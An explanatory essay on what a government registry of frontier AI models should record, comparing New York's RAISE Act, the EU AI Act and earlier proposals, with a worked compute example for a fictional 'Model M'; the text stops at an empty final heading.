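# What a Frontier AI Registration Should Contain: Training-Data Provenance, Custody of Model Weights and an Accountable Officer

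## What a frontier AI registry is for

A frontier AI registry is a government record of the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. Each developer files a set of facts with a public office and updates them when they change. Governments have long kept such records for companies, cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities, but registers of frontier AI are much newer. New York State has opened a filing portal. Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register through it by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

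Earlier AI registries were built for other purposes. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes China's algorithm registry, announced in 2021, as a tool for managing AI's effect on public opinion. It describes the European Union's AI Act database as mainly a contact directory for systems in sensitive uses such as policing and education. The paper argues that neither gives a government enough insight into what the most powerful models can do, how much computing went into them or how well their owners guard them.

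### Models, compute, weights and deployment

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called model weights. Programmers don't write these numbers by hand. A training program repeatedly feeds the function huge quantities of text or other data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute. Lawmakers like compute because it can be quantified and because more of it tends to produce a more capable model. McKernon and colleagues treat it as a proxy for capability, alongside the number of weights and the amount of training data. The proxy is loose, because better algorithms can also improve capability. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point to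 research in which such algorithms produced frontier-like abilities in smaller models.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act limits the term to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the Act, a foundation model has broad training data, general output and a range of possible tasks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the operation count includes the developer's later fine-tuning (further training of the original model).

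The weights need separate attention because they are a file that anyone with access can copy. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and adapt the model without paying to train it.

Deployment means letting people outside the developer use the model. Most often the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests and receive answers. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can shut off access. Some developers publish the weights instead, and McKernon and colleagues observe that there is then no single point of access to close. Companies also run models internally before any release.

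### Four duties that look alike

People use the word "registration" loosely for several legal duties that work quite differently. New York's law has three of them side by side, on National Law Review's account:

- Registration is a standing entry. A large frontier developer files a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, so that officials know who it is.
- Notification is a message about an event. A developer that has a critical safety incident must report it within 72 hours, or in some cases 24.
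- Publication is aimed at everyone. Developers must issue a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and large ones must also publish their safety framework.

A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful, and an official grants it after judging the case on its merits. Guha and colleagues use vaccines as an example. A manufacturer sends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies and its draft labels, then waits while the agency reviews them and sometimes inspects the manufacturer. By contrast, they compare registration to ticking a box. A person who agrees to act for a foreign government in the United States must register with the Justice Department within ten days. Doing the work without registering is an offence, but the purpose of registration is to inform the department.

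Statutes do not label registration and licensing consistently. American pesticide "registration" is effectively a licence, since the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it. Medical devices can be subject to both systems, since every manufacturer registers and lists its devices, and some riskier devices also need approval before sale. The name is therefore a poor guide for developers, and a better test is whether an official may refuse a complete and truthful filing.

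### What the entry is supposed to do

The most general case for a register comes from Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, borrows the political scientist James Scott's term "legibility": a state can only tax, protect or police what it can see, which is why early states drew up land maps and imposed surnames. She found it striking, early in 2026, that the United States had no register specifically for AI. (New York's portal came later in the year.)

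She explains why AI is harder for governments to examine than other technologies. A regulator can buy a car, take it apart and test it against known physics, and patents make inventors publish how their technology works. But the builders of frontier models keep their methods as trade secrets, university laboratories cannot reproduce the training, and nobody, including the builders, can yet read the finished weights and say what the model will do. Most of what governments know is therefore what companies have decided to tell them. The first purpose of a register is to establish which models exist, who built them and roughly how, and its other purposes depend on that information.

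A registry also records whom to contact. McKernon and colleagues take company registration as their model. A company must name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, which makes it possible to sue the company or for a regulator to act against it. The same entry saves time in an emergency. The idea has begun to spread from models to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for instance, proposes tying each AI agent to an identified legal person and treats the EU's database as a first step in that direction.

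A register also gives officials a list of models to use when applying other rules. Guha and colleagues explain how this would help with incident reports. Suppose three hospitals each report that an AI system gave dangerous advice. Unless the reports name models in the same way, officials cannot tell whether they have three problems or one, which developer to ask, or whether the model is still in use. Export controls and safety-testing rules would use the same list.

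Filings from every large developer would also let officials compare models across companies and track trends over time, which no single company can do. McKernon and colleagues hope this would improve forecasts of when AI will have particularly large effects. They add that government staff would learn about the technology by reading the filings.

It is uncertain how much of this would happen. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register, which suggests that filing by itself can improve conduct. They also cite American clinical trials, whose sponsors must post results in a federal database. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules, and officials held back from imposing fines that could run to thousands of dollars a day. They conclude that a register's benefit is clearest where a government decision depends on the information.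 By that standard, the contact details and the common list of names are easy to justify, but trend-spotting is harder to justify because it is not obvious what anyone would do differently when a filing arrives.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) was the first prominent call for a registry, published on 12 July 2023 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It proposed that each country register models near or slightly above the capability of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, without handing over the model or the data. It would then be illegal for companies, individuals and government bodies to deploy an unregistered model or use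 its services, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration. The proposal appealed to the three writers partly because honest developers would register, and anyone who went to the trouble of avoiding such a light duty would deserve a closer look.

McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into a full design in 2024. Hadfield was one of the four authors, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly collaborated on it, so the two texts come from much the same group of people. The 2024 design is for a national register inside government, which would be confidential except for a public search page where buyers could check that a model is registered. Developers would file before public deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues favour minimal reporting and recommend against attaching any licence or mandatory safety standard.

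Both proposals would ban unregistered models. The ban is the most striking feature of the first, and McKernon and colleagues also make it their main means of enforcement, comparing it to employers' duty to check that a new worker may legally work. They aim it mainly at businesses, and think prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste public money.

The two proposals differ mainly over licensing. The Carnegie proposal calls registration an "important foundational step" wherever policymakers decide that they want licences, and mentions models that help manage the power grid as a possible case. McKernon and colleagues deliberately keep registration separate from licensing. They argue that licences work in mature industries where people understand the risks and the remedies. In 2024 the methods for testing a frontier model's safety were too immature for licensing, and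 a licence would have enforced standards whose effects nobody could predict.

The proposals also differ in how much information they cover. The Carnegie call covers four kinds, while the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues covers eleven, including security measures and monitoring after release. Their design is "minimal" in the new work it requires, because developers report what they already know and need not run any extra tests.

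### Whether a register turns into a licence

The main objection to a register is that the office running it would soon move from recording models to approving them, and that smaller companies could afford to register but not to obtain approval. Guha and colleagues note that proposals do tend to bundle registration with stronger powers. For example, the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put forward in 2023 would have companies register sophisticated models with an oversight body that would also license their deployment.

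Fear of mandatory licensing shaped federal policy in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had compared the administration's plans for reviewing frontier models to an "FDA for AI". The order that President Trump signed in June made the review voluntary. According to a clause quoted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. The clause does not mention registration. Even so, Clark's *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight* reports that some AI leaders worried that voluntary review could become control over releases.

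McKernon and colleagues propose that the office may ask only for information that it can tie to one of the register's stated purposes. They deny that the register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and this rule is meant to keep it from becoming one. Officials who wanted to add a field would have to say which purpose it served, and a licensing scheme, if one ever proved wise, would be a separate instrument.

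This is a good answer to the fear that the form will grow, but a weaker answer to the fear about power, because even a short form can give officials a lot of power. If nobody may use an unregistered model, removing an entry takes the model off the market. Hadfield counts that as an advantage. In her 2026 version, officials could suspend a registration when they detected serious enough risks, for example after one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not yet tested for. Software might check a model's status at every API call. But an official who suspends an entry because the model is too dangerous has judged the model on its merits, which is what a licensing authority does. The 2023 call was narrower, mentioning de-registration only as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive filings.

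McKernon and colleagues also expect the requirements to change. Once reliable safety evaluations exist, they would make them a condition of registration. Their case against licensing therefore rests partly on the current limits of testing, and it weakens as testing improves. A limit on what a filing must contain also needs a limit on when the office can refuse one. The office must accept every complete and truthful filing, and may strike one out only if it is incomplete or false. A legislature that wants the power to stop a dangerous model can still create that power openly, with its own safeguards.

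### Provenance, custody and a named officer

Applied to particular fields, the purpose test gives a reason for three elements that go beyond a name and an address.

A provenance statement is a signed account of where a model's training data came from and how the developer obtained and processed it. It serves the first purpose, knowing what a model is, because much of a model's behaviour comes from its data. It also provides information needed to apply other rules. Hadfield, for example, mentions the lawsuits over training on copyrighted material from the internet, and notes that even developers who publish their weights often hide their data sources. Both the 2023 and the 2024 proposals call for information about training data, and the 2024 one explicitly includes provenance.

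A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held each copy of the weights, where, when and on whose authority. It is mainly useful when a copy turns up where it should not be, because officials and the developer then need to know which copies existed and who could access them. McKernon and colleagues ask developers to describe how they protect the weights, but not to record each copy. They come closest when they suggest that, for models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, governments might record who has access, as the United States does for dangerous pathogens.

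An accountable officer is a named person who answers to the authorities for a developer's registered models, so the authorities know whom to call. The 2024 design requires a telephone number and an emergency contact but makes naming senior people optional. The Carnegie call does not include a named individual. The argument for giving the officer halt authority, the power to stop a release or withdraw a model from use, is that a contact who can only pass on messages is of limited use when a model is doing harm. That power would sit inside the company, so a register could record who holds it without creating a state licensing system.

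## Deciding who must register, and when

A registration law has to specify who must file, how large a model must be to require filing, and when in the model's life the duty begins. New York and the European Union have settled these points differently. The differences are easiest to see by applying both sets of rules to one hypothetical model.

### Company, model or training project

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI law should apply to large developers instead of to particular models or uses. Their reasons concern regulation in general, but they also apply to a register. Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a secret training method badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or own two models that are dangerous only in combination. Frontier companies also change much more slowly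 than their products. It is hard to say when a model counts as new, because developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. Requiring a filing for every small change would be unworkable, but a looser rule could miss the changes that matter.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some firms to split themselves up on paper to stay below a company threshold. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. Dangerous capabilities may also spread to smaller developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" for regulating the risks behind the frontier.

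The registry proposals of 2023 and 2024 called for registering individual models. Hadfield wants buyers to be able to check that a model is registered, and a hospital could not do this if the register listed only the company. Listing only the company would also not help officials match incident reports to models.

Registering training projects, meaning planned training runs that have not yet produced a model, gives the government the earliest warning. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which the Trump administration repealed in January 2025, came close to this. As Hadfield describes it, developers had to tell the government when they were training a model above a set size. But training runs crash and restart, and developers abandon some of them, so a register of projects alone would list many models that were never produced. A project also has no customers and often no settled name.

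A register can use all three. The company files and answers for the filing, each model has its own entry under the company's name, and a large enough training run opens a new entry. New York registers only at the company level. Its disclosure statement covers the developer's identity, offices, owners and contacts. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* does not list models among the required facts, although the office in charge may ask for more. The EU registers at the model level. Providers notify the European Commission about individual models, and the Commission must publish a list of them.

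### Two thresholds

New York decides who must register by the computation used to train a model and the developer's revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Only a "large" frontier developer must register, meaning one whose gross revenue, combined with that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. California's frontier AI law uses the same two thresholds, according to Mondaq, so a developer can do the calculation once for both states.

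The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with decimal points). In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts compute as a loose proxy because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number.

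The presumption can be overridden in either direction. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, in the version consolidated to July 2026, a provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may reject the argument, and it may also designate a model that nobody has notified. New York's RAISE Act has no procedure for exempting a model from the category or adding a smaller one. It gives the state office no express power to change the threshold, only a duty to recommend changes to the law in annual reports from 2028.

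For a register, New York's fixed number is the better starting point, because a developer can tell whether it must file without waiting for an official's opinion of its model. But the number will go out of date as computing gets cheaper and ordinary models begin to exceed it. Hadfield expected this and proposed a threshold that moves with the frontier. She set the first one just above GPT-4 because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond that point, and she did not claim that models became dangerous there.

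The revenue test keeps small firms off New York's register, but it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a very large model while earning little revenue. The start-up would still have to give New York incident reports, and a transparency report if it deployed the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would catch such a company, because it covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. Spending is the better test of whether a company is working at the frontier, though accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research.

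### Counting Model M

Model M is a fictional language model. It has 400 billion weights, which engineers also call parameters, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token. Two of them produce the model's prediction, and about four more work out how to correct the weights. The first training run therefore takes

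6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

To make the raw model useful, the developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. This post-training adds 4 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.12 × 10^26.

| Point in training | Operations so far | Against the EU's 10^25 | Against New York's 10^26 |
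|---|---|---|---|
| 14% through the first run | 1.0 × 10^25 | reaches the line | 10% of the line |
| End of the first run | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 times the line | 72% of the line |
| 70% through post-training | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10 times the line | reaches the line |
| End of post-training | 1.12 × 10^26 | 11.2 times the line | 12% above the line |

Model M's classification is clear in Europe, but in New York it is a frontier model only because the RAISE Act counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original run. The New York result also depends on Model M's heavy post-training, which makes up 36% of its total operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in mid-2025 that industry observers put the usual share at 10 to 20%, and that many expected it to grow. At those shares, Model M would have used between 8 and 9 × 10^25 operations, below New York's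 threshold.

With a margin of only 12%, the counting method can decide whether Model M must be registered. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the work lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier saved copy. The RAISE Act doesn't settle either question. If Model M's total includes 1.3 × 10^25 operations from a reinforcement learning run that the developer discarded, leaving them out would put the model below the threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that an EU notification has to give the compute estimate and the method behind it. National Law Review advises New York developers to record their computing assumptions, but as a voluntary precaution. The state office can make rules to implement the Act, and a counting rule would be a sensible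 early one.

The count also depends on who did the training. Suppose one company carried out Model M's first run and an unrelated company bought the weights and did all the post-training. New York's definition of a frontier developer counts the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company would have used 10^26 operations. Two firms dealing at arm's length might therefore escape the definition, but two that planned the split together probably would not, since the Act's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert". Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the EU's rule for this case. Whoever modifies a model becomes a provider in their own right if the change is significant, and the usual sign of a significant change is using more than a third as much compute as the original training. A third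 of 7.2 × 10^25 is 2.4 × 10^25, so the second company would exceed the threshold.

### Before training, at the threshold or before release

Registration before release is the lightest option. McKernon and colleagues chose it, as did Hadfield in her 2026 paper, which sets no deadline in days. By then the model has a name, a final compute count and test results, so the developer can report facts instead of plans. The rule also works on foreign companies. A government has little control over a training run abroad, but it can make registration a condition of selling to domestic businesses. The drawback is that officials learn of the model only when it is about to go on sale, when the weights may already have existed, and been worth stealing, for months.

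A duty that begins when a model crosses the threshold gives earlier notice and rests on an event the developer can measure. In the EU, a provider has to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the AI Act's own explanation, justifies the earlier trigger on the grounds that training on this scale takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing in advance. If Model M's first run lasts 90 days at a steady pace, it passes 10^25 operations on about day 13, and a deadline based on crossing alone would fall around day 27. But the developer knew the size of the run when it booked the chips, so its two weeks start then, possibly before training does.

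New York's Act also calls for filing before training, though less clearly. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current filing, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training with the intention of passing 10^26 operations. Together, these clauses mean that Model M's developer should file before the first run if it already plans the post-training. But the Act defines a frontier model in the past tense, by the computing that went into it, so a developer could argue that it has no frontier model until the total passes 10^26. For Model M, that happens 70% of the way through post-training.

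Large developers already at the frontier must register by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. The portal belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the Department of Financial Services. After registering, a developer renews its statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes ownership or the reported information changes materially.

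Because the statement describes the company and need not list its models, a developer could release several new ones in the two years between renewals without updating it. The public would still learn of each from the transparency report that the Act requires at deployment. If a register has an entry for each model, the developer should open the entry when it commits the computing power, then update it when the model crosses the threshold and again before release. The first filing can be a few lines long, since at that stage the developer has only a plan to report.

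### Models that the triggers miss

A trigger based on release misses any model that a company keeps for itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. New York's Act covers many such models, because "develop" and "operate" don't depend on having customers. Large developers must also send DIGIT a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Act doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses entirely in other states.

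The position in Europe is less certain. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer that never meant to sell Model M could try to rely on this exclusion, even though the duty to notify can begin at the planning stage. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model with published weights and runs it only for its own purposes should have to check that the model is registered, saying that this depends on the risks of such models.

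Distilled models are another gap. A developer distills a model by training a small model on the output of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. A version of Model M with 30 billion parameters, distilled using 10 trillion tokens, would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of New York's threshold. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the version Hochul first signed, in December 2025, covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but the final text has no such clause. DIGIT would still know the company if Model M's own developer made the small version, but a competitor that made one from Model M's answers would not have to register unless it had trained a frontier model of its own.

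According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission adds the parent model's training compute to the distilled model's own when it decides whether the distilled model is a general-purpose model. If the systemic-risk threshold works the same way, the parent's 1.12 × 10^26 operations count toward the small Model M's total and put it far above the threshold. This is the better rule, and New York could adopt it by restoring the clause it dropped. It will still be hard to apply to a competitor that doesn't know, or won't say, how much compute went into the model it copied from.

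A count of training operations cannot measure what a model gains from running for longer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through a problem before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Running Model M takes roughly 8 × 10^11 operations per token. Its developer could let it generate a thousand or a million tokens before answering, or run hundreds of copies together on one task, and its training total would stay at 1.12 × 10^26.

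A company-based trigger does somewhat better, because the developer is on the register however it runs its models, but the developer's filing still won't show that anything has changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers report regularly on whether they have found major new capabilities in any of their systems, and report in between any decision likely to bring a substantial gain. Such a finding or decision could be a reason to update a model's entry on the register. Officials would find this duty harder to check than a compute count, because it relies on the developer's judgement of what is major.

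## Choosing what each registry entry contains

Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to complete New York's short registration form. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a developer to give its identity and every name it does business under, its main address and the address of each New York office, its owners, and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50% or more, so a widely held company has no owners to list.

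Nothing on the list concerns the models themselves. A developer need not state what data a model was trained on, who holds copies of its weights, or who at the company could take it out of service. The contacts receive inquiries, but the law gives them no power to act on what they hear.

The portal appears to follow the statute. According to National Law Review, a developer sets up access, confirms that the filer is authorized to act for it, and submits the disclosures the law requires.

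DIGIT, the office that runs the portal, could probably add questions about data, weights and a responsible officer without a new statute. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the office can make rules. A developer might argue, however, that the quoted clause covers only facts of the same kind as names and addresses. A longer form would also take developers more work to complete and raise their fees, because the department divides the expense of running the scheme among them.

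New York also requires developers to publish facts about their models, but outside the register. A chart in Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, drawn up before the final version became law, lists the requirements. The transparency report for each new model gives its release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A separate safety framework describes the company's internal governance and how it secures unreleased weights. The developer may redact both documents to protect trade secrets or security. Neither document has to state the model's size, compute or training data, and an official comparing six companies' models would have to work from six sets of web pages. California requires the same publications but has no disclosure statement.

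### Five schemes side by side

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty that covered much more. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. According to a 2024 review of existing rules by McKernon and colleagues, companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and who possessed the model weights, the measures protecting both the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover the following six months. The Trump administration repealed the order four months after that proposal.

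China first required filings for recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and later extended the requirement to services that generate text, images or sound. According to McKernon and colleagues' review, a filing includes the provider's name, the algorithm's field of application and a self-assessment report. The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation that includes the model's architecture and number of parameters.

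| Scheme | Facts about the company | Facts about the model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues (proposal, 2024) | Names, registration or tax number, legal form, addresses, emergency contact | Size, compute, amount and type of data, architecture, hardware capacity, test results, functions, monitoring, security, openness | Before release, then twice a year |
| New York, section 1428 (from January 2027) | Names, addresses, owners, three contacts | None listed | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model; then every two years or on a material change |
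| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Who owns and who possesses the weights | Current and planned training, protection of training and weights, red-team results | Continuing; quarterly under the Commerce proposal |
| EU AI Act | Contact details, for the database of high-risk systems | Architecture and number of parameters in the documentation; compute estimate and its method in the notification | Notification within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold |
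| China's algorithm registry (as of 2024) | Provider's name | Field of application, self-assessment report | Within 10 days of publication |

The executive order came closest to requiring a custody record, because it covered possession of the weights. A developer may own weights that are stored on a cloud company's machines, and officials looking for a stolen copy need to know who holds the weights, which New York's question about ownership does not cover. But the order covered only current possession, not the history of every copy, and it named no officer with the power to stop a model.

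### The company and the name of the model

Names, addresses and a registration number let an official establish which legal person is responsible for a model and where to send a formal demand. These facts rarely change, and supplying them takes almost no work because they are already in the developer's corporate filings. Contacts are also easy to supply but go out of date sooner, because people change jobs without thinking to update the state register.

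McKernon and colleagues would make it optional for developers to disclose their owners, board members, insurance, major clients and share of foreign ownership. New York was right to require disclosure of owners. An official worried about a hostile investor's influence over a developer cannot detect it from the company's name, and the five-year look-back also covers former investors. Keeping the entry current is difficult because frontier companies raise money often, and each round can push someone across the 5% ownership threshold, which is probably a material change that requires a new filing.

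The larger omission from New York's form is the model's name. McKernon and colleagues ask for the name of the model family, a unique name for each version, its status (on the market or recalled, for instance) and its release date. The developer already knows all of this, and an official with an incident report can use it to find out which version was involved and whether anyone can still use that version. The register should record the version's name as well as the product's, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's public name.

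### Size and compute

The size field gives an official a rough idea of what a model can do and how much computing it needs to run. McKernon and colleagues want two figures: the total number of parameters, accurate to within 10%, and the average number active during use. These can differ because some models send each token through only a small part of the network. Model M uses all 400 billion of its parameters on every token. A sparse model with the same total but 40 billion active would need about a tenth of the computing for each token, and a register that recorded only totals would not show that difference.

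Size is the easiest technical field to supply, and it never needs updating, because a model with a different number of parameters is a new version. The 10% margin seems unnecessary for the total parameter count, which a developer can read from the weights file. It makes more sense for the active count, which may vary with the input.

Officials can use the compute field to determine whether a model falls under the law and how it compares with its rivals. McKernon and colleagues would count retraining and fine-tuning, and require the reported figure to be within 10% of an independent assessment. For Model M, the developer could then report as little as 1.008 × 10^26 operations, just above New York's threshold. If the true total were 1.1 × 10^26, the developer could report 0.99 × 10^26 and appear to fall outside the law. The 10% margin is therefore too loose for deciding who must register, though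 it suits comparisons between models. The developer should report its best estimate, the method behind it and any runs it left out, so that an official can repeat the calculation.

A compute figure remains accurate, but it becomes a less reliable guide to how a model compares with newer ones. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight to nine months. If that rate held for the two years between New York renewals, a competitor could match Model M with between 1.4 and 1.8 × 10^25 operations, far below the state's threshold. Officials who use the register to rank models by capability would need to compare models of roughly the same date.

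### Data, architecture and hardware

McKernon and colleagues' summary lists the "amount, type, and provenance" of training data among the contents of an entry, but their detailed recommendation would not at first require developers to disclose where the data came from or its copyright status. Developers would report the number of tokens to within 5% and choose the types of data from a list that includes text, labelled images of people, isolated recordings of voices, genetic data and data on the toxicity of chemicals.

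The list of data types is a good field because a developer can complete it in minutes, and an official who sees genetic data ticked knows which dangerous abilities to ask about. The token count is less informative than it looks. Model M was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its developer could omit a source of 1.5 trillion and still file a count accurate to within 5%. That source would be three times the size of the whole training set of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which McKernon and colleagues put at 499 billion tokens. The developer needs to revise both answers whenever it trains the model further.

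McKernon and colleagues left out data sources for practical reasons. Developers may struggle to describe such huge collections accurately, and they regard their data as a competitive advantage. Disclosure can also expose them to lawsuits and public criticism, and McKernon and colleagues feared that the resulting opposition would delay the whole register. They suggest that a register could track provenance later. Since then the EU has begun to require a public summary of training content, so there is now a precedent for requiring some disclosure about sources. The remaining fear of lawsuits should influence how much detail developers file and who may read it, but it doesn't justify omitting the field.

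Architecture, the internal design of the model, has the weakest case for inclusion of the technical fields. McKernon and colleagues ask for the general type, the number and kinds of layers, any outside memory and the kinds of input and output, in enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones but not to copy it. They concede that regulators would find such descriptions hard to interpret or check, and that developers would have an incentive to keep them vague. It is also hard to think of a decision that would depend on the number of layers. One line stating whether the model is sparse and what kinds of input and output it has would be enough to make sense of the size and compute figures, and it would change only with a new version.

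McKernon and colleagues are more cautious about hardware. A list of data centres would help saboteurs and spies, and governments can't always keep such information secret. In 2015 attackers took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. The proposed registry would therefore mainly record the total capacity of the clusters that train and run the model, whether the developer uses its own machines or a cloud service, and the cloud provider's name.

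Officials can use the cluster's capacity to check the compute figure. Model M's first run took 7.2 × 10^25 operations over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, which is 9.3 × 10^18 operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If Model M's chips achieved 40% of their peak rate, the cluster needed a peak capacity of about 2.3 × 10^19 operations a second. A developer that claimed a cluster a quarter of that size could not have finished in 90 days even with every chip running at its peak rate, and an official could ask whether the compute, duration or capacity figure was wrong.

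The cloud provider's name takes only a few words to give, and from it officials learn which other company has the weights on its machines. Both hardware answers go out of date when the developer moves to a new cluster, which it may do between training a model and offering it to the public.

### Tests, uses and monitoring

Officials most want to know what a model can do, but this information goes out of date fastest. A test result applies only to one version of the model, tested with one method on one day. Outsiders may later find a better way to prompt the model, or fine-tune it to do something its developer never tested.

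McKernon and colleagues propose that developers report the tests they chose to run, with the methods, main scores, red-team results and any risks they found. Submitting existing summaries would add little work, but supplying the result for every test question, which McKernon and colleagues suggest where possible, would add a good deal more. Test scores in a government register could also easily mislead the public, even if no official had endorsed them. McKernon and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which people believe that a model is safe because it passed tests too crude to show otherwise.

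New York's office will already receive similar information in summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which are normally due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review. A register entry can therefore list each test with its date, the version tested and who ran it, and refer to the report for the results. An official could then see whether the latest biological-weapons test, for example, was on a version the company had since replaced.

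The proposal also asks for a few plain sentences on what the model does, any major alternative uses found during development, and links to public documentation. These take little effort to write and help non-specialists who are new to the entry. Another field describes monitoring after release, including which safety measures the developer tracks, what results trigger a response and when it would tell the government. This helps an official judge whether the company would notice a problem before outsiders, such as a hospital or a newspaper, did. The developer should update this field when its procedures change and review it after any incident that the monitoring missed.

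### Security and openness

Free-text descriptions of security are almost impossible to compare. McKernon and colleagues ask developers to describe how they protect weights, proprietary data and source code, but they also want governments to adopt a standard scale. RAND, an American research organisation, has a candidate scale that grades protection by the strength of attacker it should withstand. If the register listed a grade, its date and the assessor's name, an official could judge whether the company could keep out a foreign intelligence service, and a thief who broke into the register would not find a description of the company's defences.

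Reporting the grade would cost little, but the developer needs full-time security staff to earn it, and the government needs its own experts or outside auditors to verify it. Attack methods also change quickly, so a grade from last year may no longer hold even if the developer has changed nothing.

Openness is simpler. McKernon and colleagues ask what licence covers the model and whether users can access its weights, training data and source code, then classify the model as closed-source, open-weights or open-source. A developer that published its data but kept its weights and code private would fit none of their definitions, so a register should record the answer to each question instead of these labels.

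Timing matters more here than in any other field because a developer cannot recall weights once the public has copied them. With a twice-yearly check, officials could learn of a release months after it became irreversible. Under New York's duty to update after a material change, they could still learn of it days too late. A developer should therefore file the change before it publishes a registered model's weights.

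### Keeping the entry current

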